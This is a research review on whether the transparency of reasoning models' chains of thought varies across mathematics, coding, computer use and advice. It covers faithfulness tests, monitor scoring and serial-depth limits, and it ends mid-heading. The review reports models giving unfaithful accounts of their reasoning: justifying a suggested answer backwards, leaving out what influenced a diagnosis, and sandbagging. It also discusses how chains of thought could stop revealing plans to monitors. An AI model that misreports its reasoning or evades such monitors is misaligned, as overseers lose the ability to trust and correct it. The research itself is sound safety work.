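# Does the transparency of AI reasoning vary by type of task, and why?

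## What transparent reasoning means and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words. People read it to learn why the model did what it did, and AI developers run automated readers over it to catch misbehaviour that the final answer alone would not reveal. Both uses assume that the chain of thought is a good guide to the model, but this may depend on the task. Models can solve equations, repair programs, operate web browsers and advise people on family quarrels, and their chains of thought may be more misleading in some of these tasks than in others.

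Most capable language models will reason step by step when prompted. Reasoning models do so at length and unprompted because developers train them to, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, had their models attempt each problem sixteen times. An automatic check scored every attempt, and training then made the models more likely to produce the kind of text that had led to high scores. In mathematics, the check compares the final number with a known one. In coding, it runs tests. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, gave a point for each correct arithmetic answer and based the reward for program repair on passing the tests that the model could see.

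The check on the model's answer ignores the chain of thought, apart from a small bonus for correct layout in some set-ups. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that training therefore shapes the text only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Training neither penalises the model for writing out a bad intention nor rewards it for an accurate or readable account. The lack of a penalty is a large part of why the text can be revealing.

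### Five properties of a chain of thought

"Transparent" can mean several things, as a simple sum illustrates. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimates the total, another works out the last digit, and together they produce 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Suppose a model did the same mental arithmetic but wrote out the schoolbook derivation as its chain of thought before answering 95.

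Faithfulness is the extent to which the chain of thought describes what produced the answer. Faithfulness is low here, even though every line of the derivation is correct.

Causal reliance is how much the answer depends on the written text. To test it, a researcher can change the carried 1 to a 2, so that the derivation leads to 105. If the model still answers 95, it was not relying on what it wrote.

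Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same output. The schoolbook derivation would get full marks on both scales even though it misreports how the model found the answer. Partly for this reason, Emmons and colleagues apply their scales only to problems hard enough that the model probably needs the text to solve them.

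Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or style of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents more than 13,000 tasks that test this. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. In an example from the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the model must reason about genetics without mentioning chromosomes. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. A low score is better for oversight, because a model that can leave a word out of its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out a plan.

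Monitorability is how well a monitor (a person or model that reads the chain of thought) can infer some fact about the model's behaviour. It depends on both the fact and the monitor. For example, if the prompt for the sum had included a note giving the answer as 95, a monitor could tell from the derivation which two numbers the model was supposed to add, but not whether the model had copied the answer from the note.

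Much recent work measures monitorability because faithfulness is so hard to measure. Researchers can count a monitor's mistakes, but they cannot yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare the text with it. The two properties can vary independently. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) reports one case in which probes found an influential internal representation but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common label. In another case, the monitor succeeded, but seven analyses of the model's internals could not isolate a compact cause.

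### From computation to text, and from text to answer

These definitions depend on two separate links. The first is from the model's computation to the text, and it holds if the text describes that computation. The second is from the text to the answer, and it holds if the text determined the answer. A chain of thought can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Anthropic also examined a harder problem. Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it cannot do in its head, and the prompt included a suggested answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. The final answer may well depend on the written steps, but the steps misrepresent the computation that produced them, because they look like a calculation when Claude was searching for a way to justify the suggested answer.

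Researchers call reasoning post-hoc when the model has settled on its answer before it starts to write. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed". The written reasoning does not change the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that it may still be faithful. When adding numbers, for example, a model could carry the 1 internally, write that it did so, and give the same answer even if that sentence were later altered.

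Jia and colleagues put part of this into mathematical form. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty that remains about the answer for someone who has read only the chain of thought.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the chain of thought is known, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer. A hint that sways the model without appearing in the text violates this condition.
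- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so altering the text alters the answer.

The three conditions are logically independent. For example, the schoolbook derivation is sufficient, since anyone who reads it can predict 95, but it is not necessary if the model would have answered 95 anyway. Transcripts alone can't establish necessity, which has to be tested by changing the text and observing the effect. None of the three conditions measures the computation directly. Completeness comes closest, because it covers influences from the prompt that don't appear in the text.

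### Three tests

The hint test probes the link from computation to text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a line to the question saying, for instance, that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option.
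4. Have a second model read the chain of thought in each of those cases and judge whether it mentions the hint. The share that do is the score.

If adding the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chain of thought is not a full account of the reasoning. A chain of thought that does mention the hint can still be inaccurate, because the model may misdescribe how much the professor's opinion affected its answer.

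Zaman and Srivastava think that even the negative result proves less than people assume. A model's computation is spread across a large network, and any short account of it has to leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the text is incomplete, not that it is false. They add that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer by influencing the written reasoning. This seems right about faithfulness, but the omission is still a problem for a monitor that needs to detect the hint.

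The perturbation test checks whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues took questions that a model had already answered, put a mistake into one sentence of its reasoning and let it continue from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose a wrong one, so the written reasoning had evidently affected its answer. The same paper introduced three related tests, which cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots to see whether the extra computing time alone helps, and paraphrase it to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

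Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a stricter version. They start from questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupt a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, delete everything after it and force the model to continue from there. They do not ask for the answer in a fresh turn because the model could then work the problem out again from the question. The model may follow the error to a wrong answer, notice the error and correct it, or carry on as if the error were not there (silent bypass). Following the error is good evidence that the text constrains the answer, and silent bypass is good evidence that it does not. Correction is harder to interpret, since the model must have taken in the corrupted step in order to reject it. It is also hard to distinguish from silent bypass. Among the continuations that did not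 follow the error, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions to the judging model. Jia and Mu therefore base their conclusions on whether the error spread, and they state that their test covers only the link from text to answer.

The draft-to-answer test examines the last part of that same link. Reasoning models typically write a long draft and then a reply, which may contain its own short explanation. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewrite the draft's conclusion but leave most of the draft unchanged. In the example of the sum, the draft would now end with a total of 85. They then measure two things. Draft-answer consistency is whether the final answer matches the altered conclusion. Draft reliance is whether the model gives the same answer when it may explain itself first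 as when it must reply at once. If it does, the draft had already determined the answer.

A poor score here is not always a fault, because a model that answers 95 despite the doctored ending has caught a mistake, which users would generally want. But the draft would still have misled anyone using it to predict the model's behaviour. The drafts in these experiments also often come from a different model, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts another model's reasoning.

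Because the tests measure different things, a model may do well on one and badly on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares such measures, concludes that they capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable. Developers have not agreed on a standard set of tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report some faithfulness results but use different methods, and no leading developer reports results from a comprehensive set of tests.

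### Scoring a monitor

Several comparisons between tasks use a score called g-mean², which the 2026 paper by Xiong and colleagues adopts from earlier work. In its basic form, it is the monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate. If a hint influenced 100 answers and not another 100, a monitor that flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the uninfluenced answers. If only 5 answers in 100 were influenced, a monitor that never flagged anything would have 95% accuracy but a g-mean² of 0.

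The researchers cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused, because the model might have picked the suggested option anyway, so they run each question several times with and without the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint's total effect is 60 percentage points, or three quarters of the hinted answers given with the hint. A monitor that flags three quarters of those answers gets full credit for true positives. The true-negative rate is the geometric mean of how often the monitor clears runs without the hint and how often it clears runs in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer.

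This method is unreliable when hints have little effect. If a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 24% to 25%, it accounts for only one in 25 of them, and a monitor could earn a perfect true-positive rate by flagging only that fraction. Xiong and colleagues skip any question on which the hint has no positive effect. They also leave out whole test sets on which the total effect is below 5%, because a monitor would have almost no influence to detect. Their monitor has an advantage over one in everyday use, because its instructions include the text of the hint.

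### Four kinds of task

Three features separate the task domains: whether there is a checkable answer, how long an episode runs, and whether the model acts through tools.

| Task domain | Checkable answer | Length of an episode | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, usually a number or expression | One stretch of reasoning, then an answer | Often none |
| Coding | Largely, through tests the program must pass | From a single function to a long session in a large codebase | Often: the model edits files and runs code |
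| Computer use | Sometimes, from the state in which the model leaves the computer | Many steps, with reasoning between actions | Always: clicks, typing, commands |
| Open-ended work, such as advice | No single right answer | One reply or a long conversation | Few or none |

The boundaries are not sharp. For example, a coding check can be much looser than a mathematical one. In the program-repair task that Jia and colleagues used, a model could pass the visible tests with a table of the expected outputs, without fixing the bug.

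These features also determine which tests are easy to run. The hint test requires an answer that a hint can point to, and the draft-to-answer test requires a conclusion that can be rewritten. Both are harder to isolate when an agent works on a computer for an hour, because it reasons in pieces between actions and each action changes what it sees next. Korbak and colleagues observed in 2025 that faithfulness tests typically covered only simple question answering. Domain labels can obscure this. For example, in the 2026 paper by Xiong and colleagues, the hint test for "code" consists of multiple-choice questions about code. The closest task to open-ended work is making moral judgements on stories from Reddit, with prompts that push the model towards one verdict. The evaluation includes no computer use.

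## The view that a task's need for written reasoning decides

One explanation for the differences between tasks is that a language model can solve only some problems without writing out intermediate steps. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and no layer can pass its results back to an earlier one. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it on a later pass, so the answer depends on what the model wrote. On this view, a chain of thought is a good guide to the model's reasoning when the model could not have reached its answer without it. Otherwise, the chain of thought may have played no part in producing the answer.

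Korbak and colleagues liken the chain of thought to working memory. They argue that a model might write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task any other way (necessity), or because it tends to do so even when it could have worked silently (propensity). Reasoning written out of habit can also expose misbehaviour, but it is less dependable because a training penalty on long reasoning might reduce it, as might the model's awareness that someone is reading. Reasoning that the task requires is harder to train away, because a model that stopped writing its steps would also stop solving the problem.

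The argument also assumes that people can understand the text, but a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they learned to write by imitating people. They claim only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task must appear in the text, and note that the part that would reveal misbehavior could still be missing. Emmons and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), as evidence that hard enough tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

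### How much a model can do in one pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and find the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The length of that sequence is the computation's depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last two. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth a model can reach between one readable point and the next, where every written token counts as a readable point.

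For a standard model with L layers, D numbers representing each token and T tokens of text, the bound on this depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning, however, can increase the depth about a thousandfold, because each new pass can start from the result of the last one.

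These are upper bounds on very small operations. They don't establish which problems a model has learned to solve in one pass, but they suggest which kinds may need written reasoning. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, can't be solved in a few sequential steps with any manageable amount of parallel work. Recalling an obscure date may also be difficult, but it doesn't require many steps in sequence. If transparency depends on whether a task needs written reasoning, it should vary within mathematics, coding, computer use and advice as well as between them, because each includes some problems with many dependent steps and others that a model can solve at once.

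### Early measurements

Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model with 175 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and checked whether the model already gave its eventual answer. Their score is near 0 if the answer was fixed from the start, and higher if it depended on text still to come. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 0.26 for LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, and 0.02 for the easier of two sets of school science questions. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on three science benchmarks.

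This is roughly what we would expect from the necessity argument, except on LogiQA. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, from 42% to 43%, yet AQuA was the only benchmark where answers depended more on the written reasoning. A chain of thought can evidently change an answer without improving it. Across all eight benchmarks, how much answers depended on the written reasoning had little correlation with how much it raised accuracy.

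*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) measured only accuracy. It reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that writing out a chain of thought helped mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Results like these made it natural to treat mathematics as the domain where the chain of thought contributes to the answer.

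However, Lanham and colleagues also tested models on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, and found that models relied less on their written reasoning when the sums were easier or the model was larger. One model might therefore need written reasoning for a sum that another can solve without it.

The measure is also tied to accuracy. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated part of the work on three other families of models. They measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, a simpler measure from the same paper. Weak models often pick the same letter whatever option it stands for, so Bentham and colleagues corrected for that. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. Part of this link is arithmetic. A model that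 gets 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning, as the Anthropic model did on the easiest science questions, can change its answer on at most 8% of them. Low reliance on reasoning may then show only that the questions were easy.

### Planting errors in easy and hard problems

The perturbation test that Jia and Mu use avoids part of this problem, because they plant errors only in reasoning that had led to a correct answer. They ran it on three small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only the last of which had reasoning training. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (logic, language and arithmetic puzzles).

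They corrupted steps in seven ways. Two of these, changing a number and swapping an operator, are numerical. The other five are verbal: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy and contradicting a factual premise.

The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

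| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on the benchmarks that were harder for that model. But Jia and Mu had used only numerical errors on GSM8K and only verbal errors on the other two benchmarks, so the kind of error might have explained the gap. They therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal errors on GSM8K carried through in just 6.5% of cases, so neither kind carried through often on easy problems. Numerical errors in the multistep arithmetic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard carried through in 64.5% of cases. The size of the error hardly mattered, since the rate was 68.1% when the researchers only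 added 1 to a number.

GSM8K and multistep arithmetic are both mathematics, yet the rates at which the same model followed the same kind of error differ by a factor of 16. Llama's rate also rose, from about 12% to about 78%. On the same easy problems, Llama followed errors more often than Gemma and was worse at solving them. The label "mathematics" cannot explain these differences, because it applies to all of the problems. How hard a problem is for the particular model explains them much better.

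Jia and Mu compared difficulty with the kind of error by fitting a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, and the kind of error for 0.8%. This probably overstates difficulty's share, because multistep arithmetic has its own level on the difficulty scale and contributes only numerical errors at that level. But when they merged multistep arithmetic with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, difficulty still accounted for 97.1%.

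The kind of error can matter a great deal within a single task, though. In multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed only 18.6% of the verbal errors. In four mathematical and logical subjects from MMLU, it followed between 7.4% and 18.6% of the numerical errors. Two of those subjects, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were very hard for Gemma, and it followed about half of the verbal errors in them. So for an error to have an effect, it seems that the problem must be hard and the error must alter something the model goes on to use.

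### Need or uncertainty?

Every MMLU question has four options, and Jia and Mu used the same five verbal errors throughout, so the format cannot explain differences between subjects. Yet the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. The necessity view can explain the 52.2% rate in college mathematics, because those problems often take several dependent steps. But global facts covers topics such as literacy rates and life expectancy, which mostly require recall. The global facts rate is based on only 54 continuations, which may come from as few as four questions because one question can supply up to 15. Even so, it raises the possibility that the test measures uncertainty as well as the need for written reasoning.

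The correct answers that the test starts from very likely include lucky guesses. If a model knew 15% of the answers in a subject and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, it would score about 36%, Gemma's accuracy in college mathematics. More than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. A planted error could easily change such a guess, whether or not the model needed to write anything down.

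The most effective kind of error supports the same conclusion. On MMLU, confidently asserting a wrong answer worked 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for contradicting a premise. A confident assertion is more like a hint than a faulty step in a calculation, and a model that is unsure of the answer may adopt it. Llama did something similar when Jia and Mu put verbal errors into its GSM8K reasoning. In 97.7% of cases it wrote nothing further, apparently treating the asserted answer as final. They call this deference and leave the result out of their main comparison.

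Uncertainty explains the results on multistep arithmetic less well. If Gemma had only been uncertain of the answer, a confident verbal error should have changed its answer about as often as a changed digit did. Instead, it followed most of the changed numbers and few of the verbal errors. It seems to have calculated with numbers it read from the text, as the working-memory argument describes. This is better evidence for the view than the overall gap between benchmarks.

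Jia and Mu acknowledge that they measured difficulty by accuracy, which depends on both the task's demands and the model's competence. The necessity view concerns only how much worse the model would do if it could not write out its reasoning. Global facts and college mathematics may be equally hard for Gemma, but losing written reasoning could hurt its performance much more on one than on the other.

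### Scoring errors, reasoning training and larger models

A human check weakens the result for BIG-Bench Hard. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels, and they agreed with each other every time on whether an error had carried through. On GSM8K and MMLU, they also agreed with the automatic labels on this point. On BIG-Bench Hard, they overturned 14 of 35 cases that the software had counted as errors carried through. In those 14, the model had given the right answer, but the software had misread it because it was a word or an option letter.

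In a small random sample, the rate on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% to 24% with the human labels. The rate on MMLU was 15%, but the sample had only about 25 cases from each benchmark, so the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard could be chance. The scoring fault does not affect multistep arithmetic, where the answers are whole numbers, but the human check did not cover the numerical errors there.

The differences between tasks are smaller in DeepSeek, the reasoning-trained model. Jia and Mu's figures show that it followed the fewest errors on MMLU, where it was most accurate, and the most on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was least accurate, although they say that its rates do not vary with accuracy. DeepSeek followed just 5.1% of the errors on GSM8K, where it got only 38.5% of questions right, whereas Llama followed 62.8% on MMLU with similar accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy is misleadingly low, because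 the researchers always took its most likely next token and the model does much better with some randomness. Even allowing for that, its training seems to have mattered as well as the task.

Jia and Mu suggest that the rates are low because reasoning training taught DeepSeek to check its work. The rates could also be low because DeepSeek had already settled on its answer in its long draft, before it wrote the numbered steps that Jia and Mu corrupted. If so, the rates are weak evidence about whether DeepSeek needed the draft.

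All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a different method to study two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still writing. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that take several steps, the models seemed to be working the answer out as they wrote. Stopping a model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This supports the link between difficulty and reliance on written reasoning in larger models than Jia and Mu tested, although some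 hint tests show the opposite trend with difficulty.

Jia and Mu used probes too, to tell from Gemma's activations whether it was ignoring a planted error. The probes were 79.4% accurate, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Jia and Mu had much less success changing the behaviour by altering the activations. Their strongest intervention affected only 14 of 57 cases in which Gemma had been following the error.

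### When necessary reasoning leaves something out

A model may need its chain of thought and still not mention everything that affected the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues looked for such cases in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They removed one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when forced to answer immediately.

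Among the correct diagnoses that the model could not reach without writing, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either as a reason. Because the model needed to write to reach these diagnoses, it cannot have settled on them beforehand and then made up a justification.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the very end and needed the written reasoning for some other part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units. They generated the reasoning without the item and added it only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. Only about 7% of the usual effect of sex remained, and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine item. Both items had evidently influenced the answer by changing what the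 model wrote, even though the written reasoning did not give them as reasons.

This is a serious problem for the simple version of the view, and Bürger and colleagues propose a narrower one. They suggest that a monitor can rely on the text when the model has to spend many consecutive passes on what the monitor is looking for. Planning an elaborate deception might take that many passes, but taking a patient's sex into account does not. They have not tested this idea, and their experiments involved only harmless influences and models of up to 31 billion parameters. But it would explain how a monitor could follow the working on a hard problem and still miss a bias in the result. The transparency of a chain of thought would then depend on what the monitor is looking for as well as on the task.

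### A limit that varies between models and may move

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, directly measured whether 11 models needed to reason in writing. Dhoot gave each model small puzzles whose result pointed to one of four answer options, and compared its accuracy when it could write out its reasoning with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed to write to find the remainder when the product of two long numbers is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly all could solve short elimination puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed to write.

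Making the puzzles longer changed little. In the multiplication puzzles, this may be because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder, so extra digits can make a problem look harder to a person without requiring a longer series of steps.

Dhoot also presented the puzzles as hints to the answers of exam questions and checked whether models that followed a hint showed their working. Across all pairings of model and puzzle, the share that followed the hint without showing their working stayed below 30%, even where the model could have solved the puzzle without written reasoning. This is habit in Korbak and colleagues' sense, and it means that written reasoning can reveal how a model reached its answer even when the model didn't need to write it, at least while nothing in training discourages the habit.

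Models can also do increasingly long tasks without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures task length by how long the tasks take people, and finds that the length models can manage without writing has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject of the questions. An earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning put the doubling time at 182 days. Tasks that now require written reasoning may therefore stop requiring it, sooner in some subjects than in others, while the hardest tasks that models can do continue to depend on it.

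A change in model design could raise the limit much faster. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure to openly available models. They found that depth has grown slowly in recent years and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. But a model that passes its internal state, instead of a word, from one step to the next can continue for many steps without producing anything readable. Its depth is the depth of a single pass multiplied by the number of such steps. A looped model, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token, would raise depth less.

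OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be an early case. Its chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and some reports suggest that it uses a looped design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models that came just before it. They think greater depth plausibly contributed to the loss of monitorability, but the cause remains unclear.

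## The view that training data decides

Another explanation for the differences between tasks is that a model learns how to reason from the problems it practises on, so two models that need written reasoning equally may still write very different things. If restating the question or weighing every piece of information in the prompt tends to precede correct answers, reinforcement learning will make the model do more of it. The same network handles every task, so the model will probably bring those habits to other kinds of problem.

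On this view, transparency depends more on the mix of training data than on the task. A model that practised mainly on mathematics would reason about a tenancy dispute in much the way it reasons about algebra, and a monitor would learn about as much from one chain of thought as from the other. In a simpler version, practice makes reasoning more transparent only in the subject practised, so differences between tasks would reflect how much of each subject the developers included.

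### Habits that carry over

Skills carry over between subjects. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 58.5 to about 83, although the training problems contained almost no programming. Training on general chat had nearly the same effect. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that skills also carry over in the other direction, with fine-tuning on worked solutions to coding problems raising a model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 77.8% to 95.7%.

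Reasoning style can also carry over from training to other kinds of task. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only coding data, with the general-purpose Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Seed-Coder wrote a Python function to find the answer on 20% of the problems. Asked about the divisors of 284, for example, it outlined a procedure in pseudocode and turned it into Python. Qwen3-8B showed code-based reasoning on only 2% of the problems, all of which included code for drawing a diagram. Chen and colleagues call this carry-over "inertia", but acknowledge that the models may differ in other ways besides their training domain. On most problems, Seed-Coder took a similar approach to Qwen3-8B, so the task still had a large influence on what it wrote.

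The same researchers built a classifier that uses habits such as circular reasoning to identify which of two models wrote a chain of thought. It was right 80% to 100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty. Both models had answered the same questions, so the differences must have come from the models. The classifier did worse on models that shared a base model, which suggests that some habits date from before the reasoning training. Some evidence also suggests that habits persist when the subject changes. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 270,000 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, such as proposing a hypothesis or checking a result, and found that several of the main patterns also held in competitive programming.

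The clearest evidence that training on one type of task affects reasoning on others concerns length. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, using only mathematics problems. They penalised only attempts that were longer than the median, on problems the model had solved in every attempt. The model's responses became 32% to 42% shorter on two mathematics benchmarks. They also became 32% shorter on code, 35% on science questions and 22% on logic puzzles, with little change in accuracy.

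Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to coding-agent work in a model with 309 billion parameters, and the model's responses to mathematics and science questions became 25% and 44% shorter. A model with 30 billion parameters began to write in fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". This style mostly disappeared when they went back to rewarding only correct answers. When they kept the penalty on for too long, models began giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning.

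These experiments show that a model can learn a way of writing in one subject and use it in others. But they don't show whether its chain of thought became more or less revealing, since a solution written in Python may be just as faithful as one written in algebra.

### Training the same model on different subjects

Xiong and colleagues tested the effect on transparency directly in two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. Both had already learned to write long chains of thought, so the experiments show only the effect of further reinforcement learning.

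The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of four sets: 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following problems, which require a reply that meets conditions a program can check, such as a word limit. They trained another copy on all four sets and another on everything except instruction following. Each run lasted 800 steps, and the reward depended only on the answer and its layout. During training, the researchers gave the models hint tests and scored their monitorability with g-mean².

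The table shows how much g-mean² rose, averaged over the two models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the score before training. The late gain is the further change from that early peak.

| Training problems | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
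| All four sets | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The choice of training problems mattered. Training on instruction following produced nearly three times the early gain of training on science, and the full mixture produced the largest gain overall. Most of the improvement came early, and part of the gain from mathematics was later lost.

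The early figures are probably somewhat too high. Scores vary by chance from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next, so the best of several will tend to beat the starting score even if training had no effect. The gain of 0.06 from science could be partly due to this. The comparison between training sets is more reliable, because the same bias affects every row.

The results count against the simple version of the view, that training on a subject makes a model's reasoning more transparent in that subject. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its g-mean² on science questions, and lowered it much more on code and on a sandbagging test, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to hide what it knows. Instruction-following practice, which did not teach science, code or medicine, produced a larger average gain on tests in those subjects than training on code or science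 did.

The broader version, in which a model acquires general habits, fits better because scores on science, code and general knowledge tended to rise and fall together during training. But the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the training sets' content from the effect of their size. Over 800 steps of 128 problems each, each science problem came up about 28 times, each problem in the other single-subject sets about 20 times, and each problem in the full mixture between five and six times. Xiong and colleagues attribute the mixture's success to its diversity, but less repetition may also have helped.

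They also checked whether the scores depended on their choice of monitor. A second monitor gave very similar results on the medical exam questions, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation on the coding questions was only 0.62. The findings about code are therefore less certain than the others.

### The effect of instruction following

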